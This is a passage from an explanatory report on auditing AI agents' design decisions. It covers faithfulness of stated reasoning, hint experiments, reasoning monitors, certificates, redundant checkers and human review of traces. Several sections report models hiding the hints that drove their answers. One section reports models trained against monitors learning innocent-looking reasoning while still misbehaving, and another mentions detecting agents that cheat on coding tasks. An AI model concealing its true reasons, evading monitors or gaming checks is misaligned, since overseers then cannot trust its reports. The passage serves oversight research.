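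Held-out checks may also catch less than hoped. Gabor and Lynch (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that such checks only minimally improved the detection of cheating by coding agents, while a language model judging the work was highly effective in clear-cut cases.

Finally, the record should state why the agent chose the cases it ran. In a grid study, it could state that the agent ranked the pairs by loading, simulated the top 80 and left out the other 955. It could also give the severity of the last few pairs simulated, because if those were still severe, the search probably stopped too early. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write, but the reason it gives may be a bad one.

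A reviewer can test the agent's choice of cases by running another 80 simulations chosen by a simple rule. In the test by Mylonas and colleagues, one such rule, the loading screen, found about ten of the 20 worst pairs on average, and GPT-5.5 found six. The second search would therefore have found at least four pairs that GPT-5.5 missed. It would also have doubled the number of simulations, and on average the two searches together would still have missed at least three of the worst pairs.

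## Do the agent's written reasons show why it chose the design?

An agent in a grid study might write that it simulated 80 pairs of branches because they carried the heaviest loads. A reviewer can use the loading figures to confirm that these pairs carried the heaviest loads, but it is harder to confirm that the agent picked them for that reason. The agent might have picked them for some other reason and written a sensible explanation anyway.

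Stated reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text in which a model gives its steps or reasons. Many current models first write a long draft, often called thinking tokens, and then an answer for the user with a shorter explanation. The model computes each new word from all the text so far, so the draft can affect the answer. But most of that computation never appears as text, so the stated reasoning may leave out some of what determines the answer. Stated reasoning is faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output.

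Researchers often assume that a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers and estimated that 21.7 percent had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the stated reasoning were not faithful. This was true of 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous robots.

### Four conditions for a faithful account

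Suppose an agent has to choose between two titanium brackets for an engine casing. It writes that both carry the load, that A weighs 1.2 kg and B 1.9 kg, that the engine is over its weight target, and that A is therefore the better choice. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for calling such an account faithful:

- Causal relevance. Each step has to make a difference. If the agent would still choose A after someone changed its text to say that A was heavier, the step about weight is irrelevant.
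- Causal dependence. The conclusion has to come from the reasoning. This condition fails if the agent settled on A because a note in the project folder said the chief engineer preferred it, then wrote a correct argument about weight.
- Completeness. The text has to disclose every important cause, though not every internal calculation. If both the weight and the note influenced the agent, an account that mentions only weight is incomplete.
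- Soundness. The reasoning has to meet the proper standards of the field. It would be unsound to conclude that both brackets carry the load from the alloy's strength at room temperature, if the casing runs at 400 °C.

Soundness differs from the other three conditions because it concerns whether the choice was justified more than why the agent made it. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. An accurate report of bad reasoning would still help an auditor, since it shows what to fix.

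An unfaithful account may still have some use, depending on how it fails. Barez and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, which the table applies to the brackets.

| Failure | Example | How to find it | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a bias | The agent follows the chief engineer's note and writes only about weight. | Remove the note and rerun. | Very little, because it misleads the reader about the cause |
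| Silent correction | The agent writes 2.1 kg for A in one step and uses 1.2 kg in the next. | Read the text for contradictions. | The answer may be right even though the written route to it is wrong. |
| Hidden shortcut | The agent compares the weights but also relies on similar designs from its training. | Examine the model's internal computation. | A partial account, useful once someone has checked it |

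### Planted hints and edited steps

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's answer, so researchers change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if a feature of the prompt changes the answer but appears in none of the explanations, the model cannot have reached its answer through the written reasoning alone.

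In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in exam questions, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign that an explanation is honest.

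Barez and colleagues also describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that fitted. An agent that knows the required safety factor could do the same with a stress calculation.

Other experiments edit the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with dots. In one question, 30 percent of a population owned a television and 24 percent of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the model's reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the answer choices, and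 chose another wrong answer. The model was clearly using its written steps in this case, but the results varied widely across eight tasks. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions, which the model could mostly answer without it.

### Tests of agents and newer models

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied this kind of editing to an agent built on GPT-4o. A program reversed the first step of the agent's reasoning, and the agent continued from there. A second model then judged whether the final answer had changed. The answer stayed practically the same in 92 percent of general-knowledge cases and 96 percent of science cases, but in only 20 percent of mathematics cases. In one run, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming,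 and it still reached its original answer.

These figures deserve caution. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but discusses 30 audited traces, and the three percentages cannot all come from those 30, since 96 percent requires at least 23 traces and 92 percent at least 12, which together exceed 30. The interpretation is also questionable, because Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it did so in writing, the text may be a fair account of how it reached the answer. An engineer who spotted and corrected a false figure in the notes would also fail this test.

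*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 16 models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. The table shows how often a deletion changed the answer for six of the models.

| Model | Judging the tone of short reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not available | 53.7% |
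| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |

The low scores of Claude Opus 4.6, the model from the GKN preprint, may be less alarming than they seem, because a model can score low even when it needs its written steps. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96 percent of the mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps and 2 percent when it did not. Yet deleting any single sentence hardly mattered, perhaps because the others contained enough to reconstruct it. In the bracket example, if someone deleted the sentence with the two weights, a later sentence that called A the lighter bracket would still lead to A.

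The type of task also matters. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with either one clear signal or two that conflicted, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Deleting written steps changed Claude Opus's answer 3 percent of the time with a single signal and 35 percent with conflicting ones. Design choices often involve conflicts, such as weight against strength, so the written steps may matter more there than in the simple tests. A firm that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would need new measurements, because the scores differ so much between models.

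Newer open-weight models acknowledged hints more often than the models in Chen's tests. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models on 498 exam questions, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied widely by type of hint, from 79.4 percent for a stolen answer key to 53.9 percent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. For an engineering firm, the nearest equivalent of a previous answer is probably last year's design.

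Agents often find such influences in files they open, and they seem less likely to disclose influences they find this way. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for instance on politics or ethics. The information came in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as either a plain summary or raw emails and notes. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning included a decision to follow it. All 15 models stated this less often when the information came from a tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.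 Both conditions that reduced disclosure are present when an agent opens an email thread and has to infer from it that the chief engineer prefers bracket A.

### How much a missing mention proves

Some of the written reasons may leave out the hint because it had no effect. In Young's study, any switch to the suggested answer counted as influence. Reordering the options produced 186 such switches, so chance could account for a fair share of the 650 that followed the claim about an earlier answer. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, 43 to 58 percent of answers matched the preference, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides, so some of those answers would have matched without its influence.

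The scores also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases from Young's experiment. A keyword search gave 74.4 percent, a combination of keywords and a panel of language models gave 82.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet alone, with a stricter standard, gave 69.7 percent. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the panel and Sonnet differed by 30.6 percentage points. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice Chen's 39 percent. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model. An auditor can therefore learn very little from a faithfulness score if the supplier doesn't disclose how it was measured.

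Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, because any short text has to leave out some of what went on inside the model. When they replaced all of the reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. They also sampled many answers to the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the small model Gemma 3 mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90 percent of the time. Two other small models stayed below 50 percent, and extra attempts barely increased mentions of hints hidden in formatting.

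This is a fair defence of the models, but it is less reassuring to an auditor. The audit record contains the text from one run, so it doesn't help much that another of the 16 would have mentioned the chief engineer's note. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but they regard any notable amount of unfaithfulness as dangerous in critical uses.

### Reasoning that the task requires

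A model can follow a professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. A clue that takes more work to use may leave more evidence in the model's written reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested three models on mathematics problems that were too hard for them, but gave them clues to the answers. One clue was a fake software note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. A model that got the problem right had almost certainly used the clue.

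The researchers collected 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. The model plausibly hid both its use of the clue and the steps for decoding it in only three of these runs. This standard is more lenient than Chen's because showing the steps was enough. The models' written reasoning still often did not openly state that they were using a clue, even a complicated one.

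Incomplete written reasoning can still be good enough for a monitor. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the solver's reasoning and guess whether it had used a clue, without showing o3 the clue. o3 caught 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 percent of those without one. It did almost as well with simple clues that the solver often failed to acknowledge. One likely reason is that a model's reasoning looks odd when it jumps to the right answer without solving the problem.

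But if only 100 of 10,000 runs depended on a hidden clue, the monitor would flag about 99 of them, along with about 376 runs that did not. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them more open about doing so. Monitoring may also stop working if developers train models against it. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models that lost reward for suspicious reasoning learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and kept misbehaving.

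*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports similar evidence from small agents that use tools. In one task, an agent must not move locked files. The researchers prepared two versions of the agent's history that differed only in whether one file was locked, then swapped the reasoning between them. The agent's next action followed the reasoning it was given, even when that reasoning contradicted the history. Tracking which files are locked requires some computation, which the agent seems to have done in its written reasoning.

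An engineering auditor may find evidence of some problems in an agent's written reasoning but not others. An agent that adjusted a dozen inputs until the stress fell just below the limit would probably have left signs of it there, but one that simply favoured the first bracket on the list might have left none.

### When the record contains only a summary

Most of these tests need the model's full reasoning, which many firms will not have. Closed frontier models do not show their native reasoning in plain text, according to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), a study of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, left out OpenAI's models for this reason. Depending on the vendor and the settings, a customer may receive a summary, an encrypted block that only the vendor can read, or only the final answer and its explanation.

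A firm that keeps only the agent's final answer can lose a lot of evidence about why the agent chose it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the drafts and answers of the same 12 open-weight models in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Draft and answer | 32.4% |
| Draft only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
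| Neither | 11.8% |

In the 819 cases from GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the drafts mentioned the hint and none of the answers did. The figures for drafts are probably too high, because Young counted keywords such as "consistent", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long draft for other reasons. But the gap is large enough that the closing explanation is not a substitute for the draft.

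A vendor's summary might leave out a mention of a hint, and the customer cannot tell whether it did. Editing the summary and rerunning the agent would not test the draft, because the model never worked from the summary. The record should label each piece of reasoning as raw text, a summary, an encrypted block or a later explanation. Vendors change how they provide reasoning, so the firm should keep a dated copy of the documentation for the version it used. An encrypted block is worth keeping only if the vendor has agreed to decrypt it for an investigation.

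### Changing the factor that the agent called decisive

An auditor can test a stated reason without seeing the draft by changing the facts and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful self-description as a form of consistency, in which a model's account of its behaviour has to match what it does on other inputs.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a test works. The researchers asked the model Gemma 3 to explain a short program whose function had two parameters named max and min. Gemma 3 misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

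Asking the agent whether a change would have altered its choice is a poor substitute for testing the change. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and a different model trained on the same examples predicted it just as well. They found no sign that a model has special knowledge of what causes its behaviour. Tools that read a model's internal activity did not help Claude Opus 4.8 make these predictions. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) switched off internal features in five small open-weight models and found that some of the features that drove the answer never appeared in the written reasoning. That kind of test requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have.

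For the brackets, the auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim (A won because it was lighter), the expected effect of a change and the result that would count against the claim.
2. Restore a copy of everything the agent had in front of it just before it chose, including the stored simulator results, with no connection to live systems.
3. Rerun the choice 30 times with nothing changed.
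4. Swap the two weights wherever they appear and rerun it 30 times.
5. Restore the weights, remove the chief engineer's note, which the agent never mentioned, and rerun it 30 times.

Suppose the agent chooses A in 27 of 30 runs with nothing changed, 4 of 30 with the weights swapped and 26 of 30 without the note. The swap reduces how often it chooses A by 77 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 93. The weight clearly affects this agent's choice, and there is no sign that the note does. Five runs of each kind would be too few. If A won five times before the swap and three times after it, both losses would fall after the swap 22 percent of the time even if the swap had no effect.

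Other results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The choice follows the weight but not the note. | Weight influences the choice in this set-up. Causes that nobody tested may still be missing from the account. |
| The agent still chooses A when A is heavier. | Weight was not decisive on its own. |
| The choice changes when the note is gone, but not when the weights are swapped. | The stated reason is probably a rationalisation. |
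| The choice changes in both tests. | The agent was right about weight but left out another cause. |
| The agent chooses A about half the time with nothing changed. | The original choice owed much to chance, and no single factor settled it. |

If the agent still chooses A after the swap, the auditor should read its new explanations. If the agent now cites A's stiffness, it may have favoured A all along and looked for a reason, or it may have had two good reasons from the start, either of which was enough. Changing the weight and the stiffness together would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

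The edit can also be flawed. Karvonen and colleagues discard experiments that change several things at once or whose results shift with trivial rewording. Changing a bracket's weight can also change its cost and the loads from vibration. An agent with access to the drawings may recalculate the weight from the volume, find the old figure and ignore the edit. It may be cleaner to edit the requirement rather than the brackets, for instance by stating that the engine is well under its weight target.

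Even a clear result shows only what the agent tends to do, and the recorded run could have been an exception. The test also depends on the same model still being available, so a firm should run it soon after an important decision.

The GKN runs came close to such a test. The agent carried on in all ten runs without an instruction to stop, but stopped in the ten runs where it followed that instruction. If it had said in the earlier runs that it was continuing because the deviations were minor, it would have left out the main cause, which was the lack of an instruction to stop.

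## Can a decision be accepted without knowing the agent's reasons?

Suppose an auditor finds that the agent chose bracket A because of the chief engineer's note, although it gave the bracket's weight as its reason. The bracket still weighs 1.2 kg, and whether it bears the load doesn't depend on why the agent chose it. Engineers have long accepted designs from colleagues who worked partly from habit or a hunch, because they could test the designs. By the same reasoning, a firm could accept an agent's work without knowing the agent's reasons.

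The firm would still need some basis for trusting the result. It could check each result independently, or it could rely on the agent's record with similar work.

### Results that come with a proof

For some problems, a program can return a proof along with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes these certifying algorithms, which take an input x and return an output y and a witness w. A separate program, the checker, accepts the answer only if w proves that y is correct for x. The checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so it is easier to get right.

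Suppose a firm wants to divide electronic units between two cabinets so that no two units that interfere with each other share a cabinet. If a program finds such a division, the witness is the list of which unit goes in which cabinet, and the checker confirms that every interfering pair is separated. If the program reports that no division exists, the witness is a ring of an odd number of units, each of which interferes with the next. The units would have to alternate between cabinets around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. The user has to understand that argument, but not how the program found the ring or why such a ring always exists when no division does.

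A certificate can also prove that nothing better exists. Say a grid needs 100 megawatts for an hour. Generator A can supply up to 60 at $20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B can supply the rest at $30. An agent proposes a = 60 from A and b = 40 from B, which costs $2,400. Because a + b must be at least 100 and a cannot exceed 60, every possible plan costs

20a + 30b = 30(a + b) − 10a ≥ 3,000 − 600 = 2,400.

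Linear-programming duality can prove that no plan is cheaper than the agent's, whether the agent solved the problem properly or copied last week's schedule. McConnell and colleagues use this technique to build certificates for many larger problems. Oertel's thesis covers solvers for hard combinatorial problems and includes a checker that has been formally proved correct. A solver can produce these certificates without any change to its internal reasoning.

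In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the sender of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys a safety policy defined in advance. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the sender. GKN could in principle require a proof that an agent's script writes only to its output folder. But a script that left out the 1.04 factor could still pass, because the policy only covers where the script writes.

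### Design questions without a certificate

McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but also of many problems without one. A certificate covers only the problem as stated, so the proof about the two generators is useless if the grid actually needs 120 megawatts.

Some engineering questions have a short proof for only one answer. If one simulated pair of failures overloads a line, that proves, within the model, that the grid cannot withstand every pair. A proof that it can is usually longer. In the 39-bus test, the scoring program had to run all 1,035 pairs.

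Checking whether a bracket will last 20 years in service is harder still, because a checker can test the solver's arithmetic but not the assumed loads, temperatures and material properties. Partial checks are still useful. At Sleipner A, comparing the forces with the total water load would have shown that they were wrong.

When there is no certificate, firms tend to ask another program, model or person for a second opinion. That helps only if the second opinion doesn't contain the same mistake. Engineers use the term "common-mode failure" for a single cause that defeats several supposedly separate safeguards.

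### Programs that failed together

N-version programming means writing several programs from one specification, running them all and taking the majority answer. If three programs each failed independently in one case in 1,000, two or more would fail together in about three cases in a million. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

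*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

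Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This actually happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake.

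Knight and Leveson also point out that this was one small application, and that extra versions may still help, but less than they would if versions failed independently. When supporters of the method attacked the experiment, the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop the programs would do little to prevent shared failures. A slightly reworded prompt may therefore add little independence, though the study did not cover language models.

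### A second model or a second source

For an AI agent's decisions, the source of the checker's facts may matter more than which model does the checking. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents propose changes to simulated computer systems, such as restarting a job or altering a database. A commit gate checks each proposal before it is carried out. In this study, two model-based checks both had to approve. The table shows how often they approved an unsafe proposal.

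| | Both checks used the agent's data source | One check used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same checking model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different checking models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source cut the approval of unsafe proposals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points for changing the model. The difference was largest when the agent's source was out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals if both relied on that source, but 7.3 percent if one had fresh data. When every source was out of date, they still approved 41.4 percent.

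The researchers also replaced the language models with simple programs whose errors were independent by design. Two different checkers still approved 65.9 percent of unsafe proposals when the source was shared, compared with 22.8 percent when it was independent. Perfectly independent checkers would therefore not have solved the problem.

All the models were small, with at most about 10 billion parameters, so the percentages probably don't apply to leading models. A second source also helps only if the checker can interpret it, and the benefit disappeared in a test on financial tables. One checking model rejected every answer there, and the other approved 20 percent of wrong answers when given the correct table and 17 percent when given a corrupted one.

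The safest gate in the study used no language model. In 216 trials on a real database, the database rechecked every condition in the same operation that made the change, and no unsafe change went through. In 36 of the trials, another program altered the data after the models' checks but before the action. Every gate that relied only on those earlier checks let through the same 12 unsafe changes. An engineering firm faces a similar risk if someone replaces a load file between the check and the simulation. The firm could have the solver reject any file whose hash differs from the approved file's.

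At GKN, a second model that read the same task description would probably apply the same 1.04, right or wrong, so the manufacturer's own notice would be a much better check. In the preprint's ten-run test, the judge and the agent were also the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the reference loads came from an engineer's session with that agent. Pradas Gómez and colleagues reduced the risk of shared errors by having a company expert check the reference loads and all ten of the judge's verdicts, but they acknowledge that this kind of review becomes impractical with hundreds of test cases.

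### Trusting a process that usually gets it right

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup is more likely to be followed by another if it came from a reliable machine than if a bad machine made it by luck. Smart, James and colleagues argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning, usually without saying so.

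*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies the idea to computer simulations. If justified belief in a simulation's results required following every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of a large one. Under the paper's theory, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does comes from four sources: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Researchers must also be able to say why they trust each source. An engineer can therefore accept an agent's decision without knowing its reasons, but still needs an argument that the agent is reliable.

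A good score does not by itself justify accepting an agent's decision without knowing its reasons. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that sorted ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with about 95 percent accuracy. Durán argues that this accuracy did not justify believing that a person was a criminal, because the network had no connection to what is known about crime. Similarly, an agent that recognised sound designs by the word "approved" in their file names could have an excellent record until somebody renamed the files.

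The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a single grave error can destroy trust in a process even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) answers with the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. Durán blames the evidence people used, since success on the old rocket did not show that the software suited the new one. This diagnosis is fair, but an engineer needs to know before launch which differences matter, and here that depended on an internal feature of the software, its number format. Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) questions whether anyone can account for a tool's reliability while leaving out such features.

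Pradas Gómez and colleagues expect resistance to agents in certification work because agents are probabilistic and can be wrong. They argue that companies should judge an agent by its track record on test tasks and not reject it for failing to behave like a fixed script. They cite John von Neumann's 1956 demonstration that engineers can use redundancy to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. Redundancy works much less well when the parts fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. But their proposal does not depend on the track record alone, because they would also keep the engineer accountable for reviewing each output.

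### How much ten passes prove

If an agent fails a fraction f of its runs, independently each time, its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten passes, that gives 1 − 0.05^0.1 ≈ 0.259. The agent may fail much less often than this, but one that failed 26 percent of the time would still pass ten runs in a row about once in 20 attempts.

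| Runs, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The runs of 29 and 299 correspond to two standard levels of proof for the strength of aircraft materials, which Pradas Gómez and colleagues use as a comparison. They recommend at least ten runs before deploying an agent, and more where the stakes are higher. If one run fails, a firm would need about 4,700 runs in total, instead of 2,995, to show a failure rate below one in 1,000.

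The main obstacle is that somebody has to know the right answer for each task. Computing time is a smaller one, since 3,000 runs would cost $6,000 at two dollars a run, the price of the welding-workshop models. Running one task 3,000 times takes less work, but it measures only how consistently the agent handles that task. An agent can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as the one that doubled the demand in SimuLean was.

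The bound therefore applies only to tasks like those in the test. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance of forming a true belief from a model's output with the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. For GKN, that set is the loads it will receive, including ones with oddities nobody has seen yet. Zheng and colleagues tuned a gate to let through unsafe actions in at most 5 percent of tasks, and the rate was 1.9 percent on new tasks with familiar types of fault. It rose to 26 percent when they left one type of fault out of the tuning, and to 16 percent when they left out another.

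Testing is an impractical way to show that failures are very rare. By the same formula, showing fewer than one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that adding extra versions of the software does not solve this problem, because experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

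### When the agent changes

A track record applies only to the combination of model, prompt, tools and documents that produced it. At GKN, adding one instruction made the agent stop instead of carrying on. Pradas Gómez and colleagues therefore require a firm to repeat its tests after any change to the combination.

A model that is better on average may still fail at something the old one did correctly. The old model's record gives some reason for optimism, but the bound calculated from it no longer applies. If a firm handles 100 deliveries a year and replaces the model every year, it will never collect 3,000 real cases on one version. It has to rely mostly on a stored set of test tasks, which soon stops being a fair sample if engineers keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes them.

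Testing an agent and checking its decisions can together limit how often errors go undetected. If an agent fails in at most 26 percent of runs and a check misses 5 percent of its errors, undetected errors affect at most 1.3 percent of runs. The 5 percent has to be measured on errors this agent really makes. If the check depends on the same outdated file as the agent, it may miss all the errors that file causes.

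### Which decisions still need an argument

An independent check can be enough when it covers everything the firm needs from the result. If an agent writes a script to convert force values from pounds to newtons, for example, ordinary software can check every number, so nobody needs to know why the agent wrote the script as it did.

A track record is better suited to frequent, similar tasks where mistakes do little harm and are soon noticed. An agent that drafts simulation inputs might waste an afternoon once in 100 attempts, and a firm can decide whether the time saved is worth it. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for the final approval of an engine part.

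Rare or irreversible decisions need an argument that somebody can examine. One example is whether GKN's agent should continue with a delivery that does not fit the procedure. Such deliveries may vary too much for past successes to show whether it should. A new type of structure raises a similar problem. US rules for large aircraft accept structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure.

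An engineer can justify a decision with reasons the agent did not use. Bracket A's weight and a strength test can support choosing it, even if the agent picked it because of the chief engineer's note. The agent's reason matters more when the firm considers letting the agent make the next choice alone. An agent that follows such notes will choose badly once a note is wrong, and the firm could not predict this from a record built up while the notes were right.

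## Can reviewers find errors in a trace, and what does an engineer's signature add?

A recorded argument is of little use if nobody can find its weak points. Agents produce far more text than people read. In a 2026 study of 14 researchers who use AI agents, 13 said they usually skim what an agent produces, and only two said they read it from beginning to end.

### Seeing what the agent did

For the study in *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each researcher for two research questions and had an agent work on them unattended. The average run took 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. The agent also put off about 22 options per run and ruled out another six.

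Each researcher then had 20 minutes to review each run. The six review tasks came from problems that other researchers had described in interviews, such as working out what an agent had decided and why. Each researcher reviewed one run with an ordinary chat log and a file viewer, and the other with Atlas, which added a tree with separate branches for the options the agent had pursued, deferred or ruled out.

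The ordinary log contained the same abandoned options, but participants often failed to notice them. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with the tree and 3.8 without it, and all 14 participants preferred the tree for this purpose. These are opinions, since Suh and colleagues did not measure whether the tree helped anyone judge a run more accurately. Some participants found the two displays equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted each other. In a later trial, one participant used the tree to catch an error. The chat summary suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset.

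In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), twenty people answered questions about the traces of coding agents, using either the ordinary log or a diagram of the steps. They got 76 percent right with the log and 95 percent with the diagram, and answering with the diagram took less than half as long.

### Seeing whether it was right

A better display helps less when people have to judge the agent's answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with employees of a large technology firm. In one task, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

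In the next study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge an agent's finished answers. They recognised 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the process looked reasonable. An engineer reading an orderly trace of a stress analysis could easily make the same mistake.

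The last study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Participants correctly judged 77 percent of answers with the list and 73 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the list (4.8 out of 7) than without it (3.6).

Reviewers may not even agree on whether an agent checked its own work. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), human reviewers' agreement on this question scored 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic detector did no better, and counted it as a check when an agent stuck in a loop repeated a call.

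### Models that search for errors

A firm could ask another model to look for the errors. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the usual starting point for measuring how well this works, provides 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent for naming both the location and type of an error.

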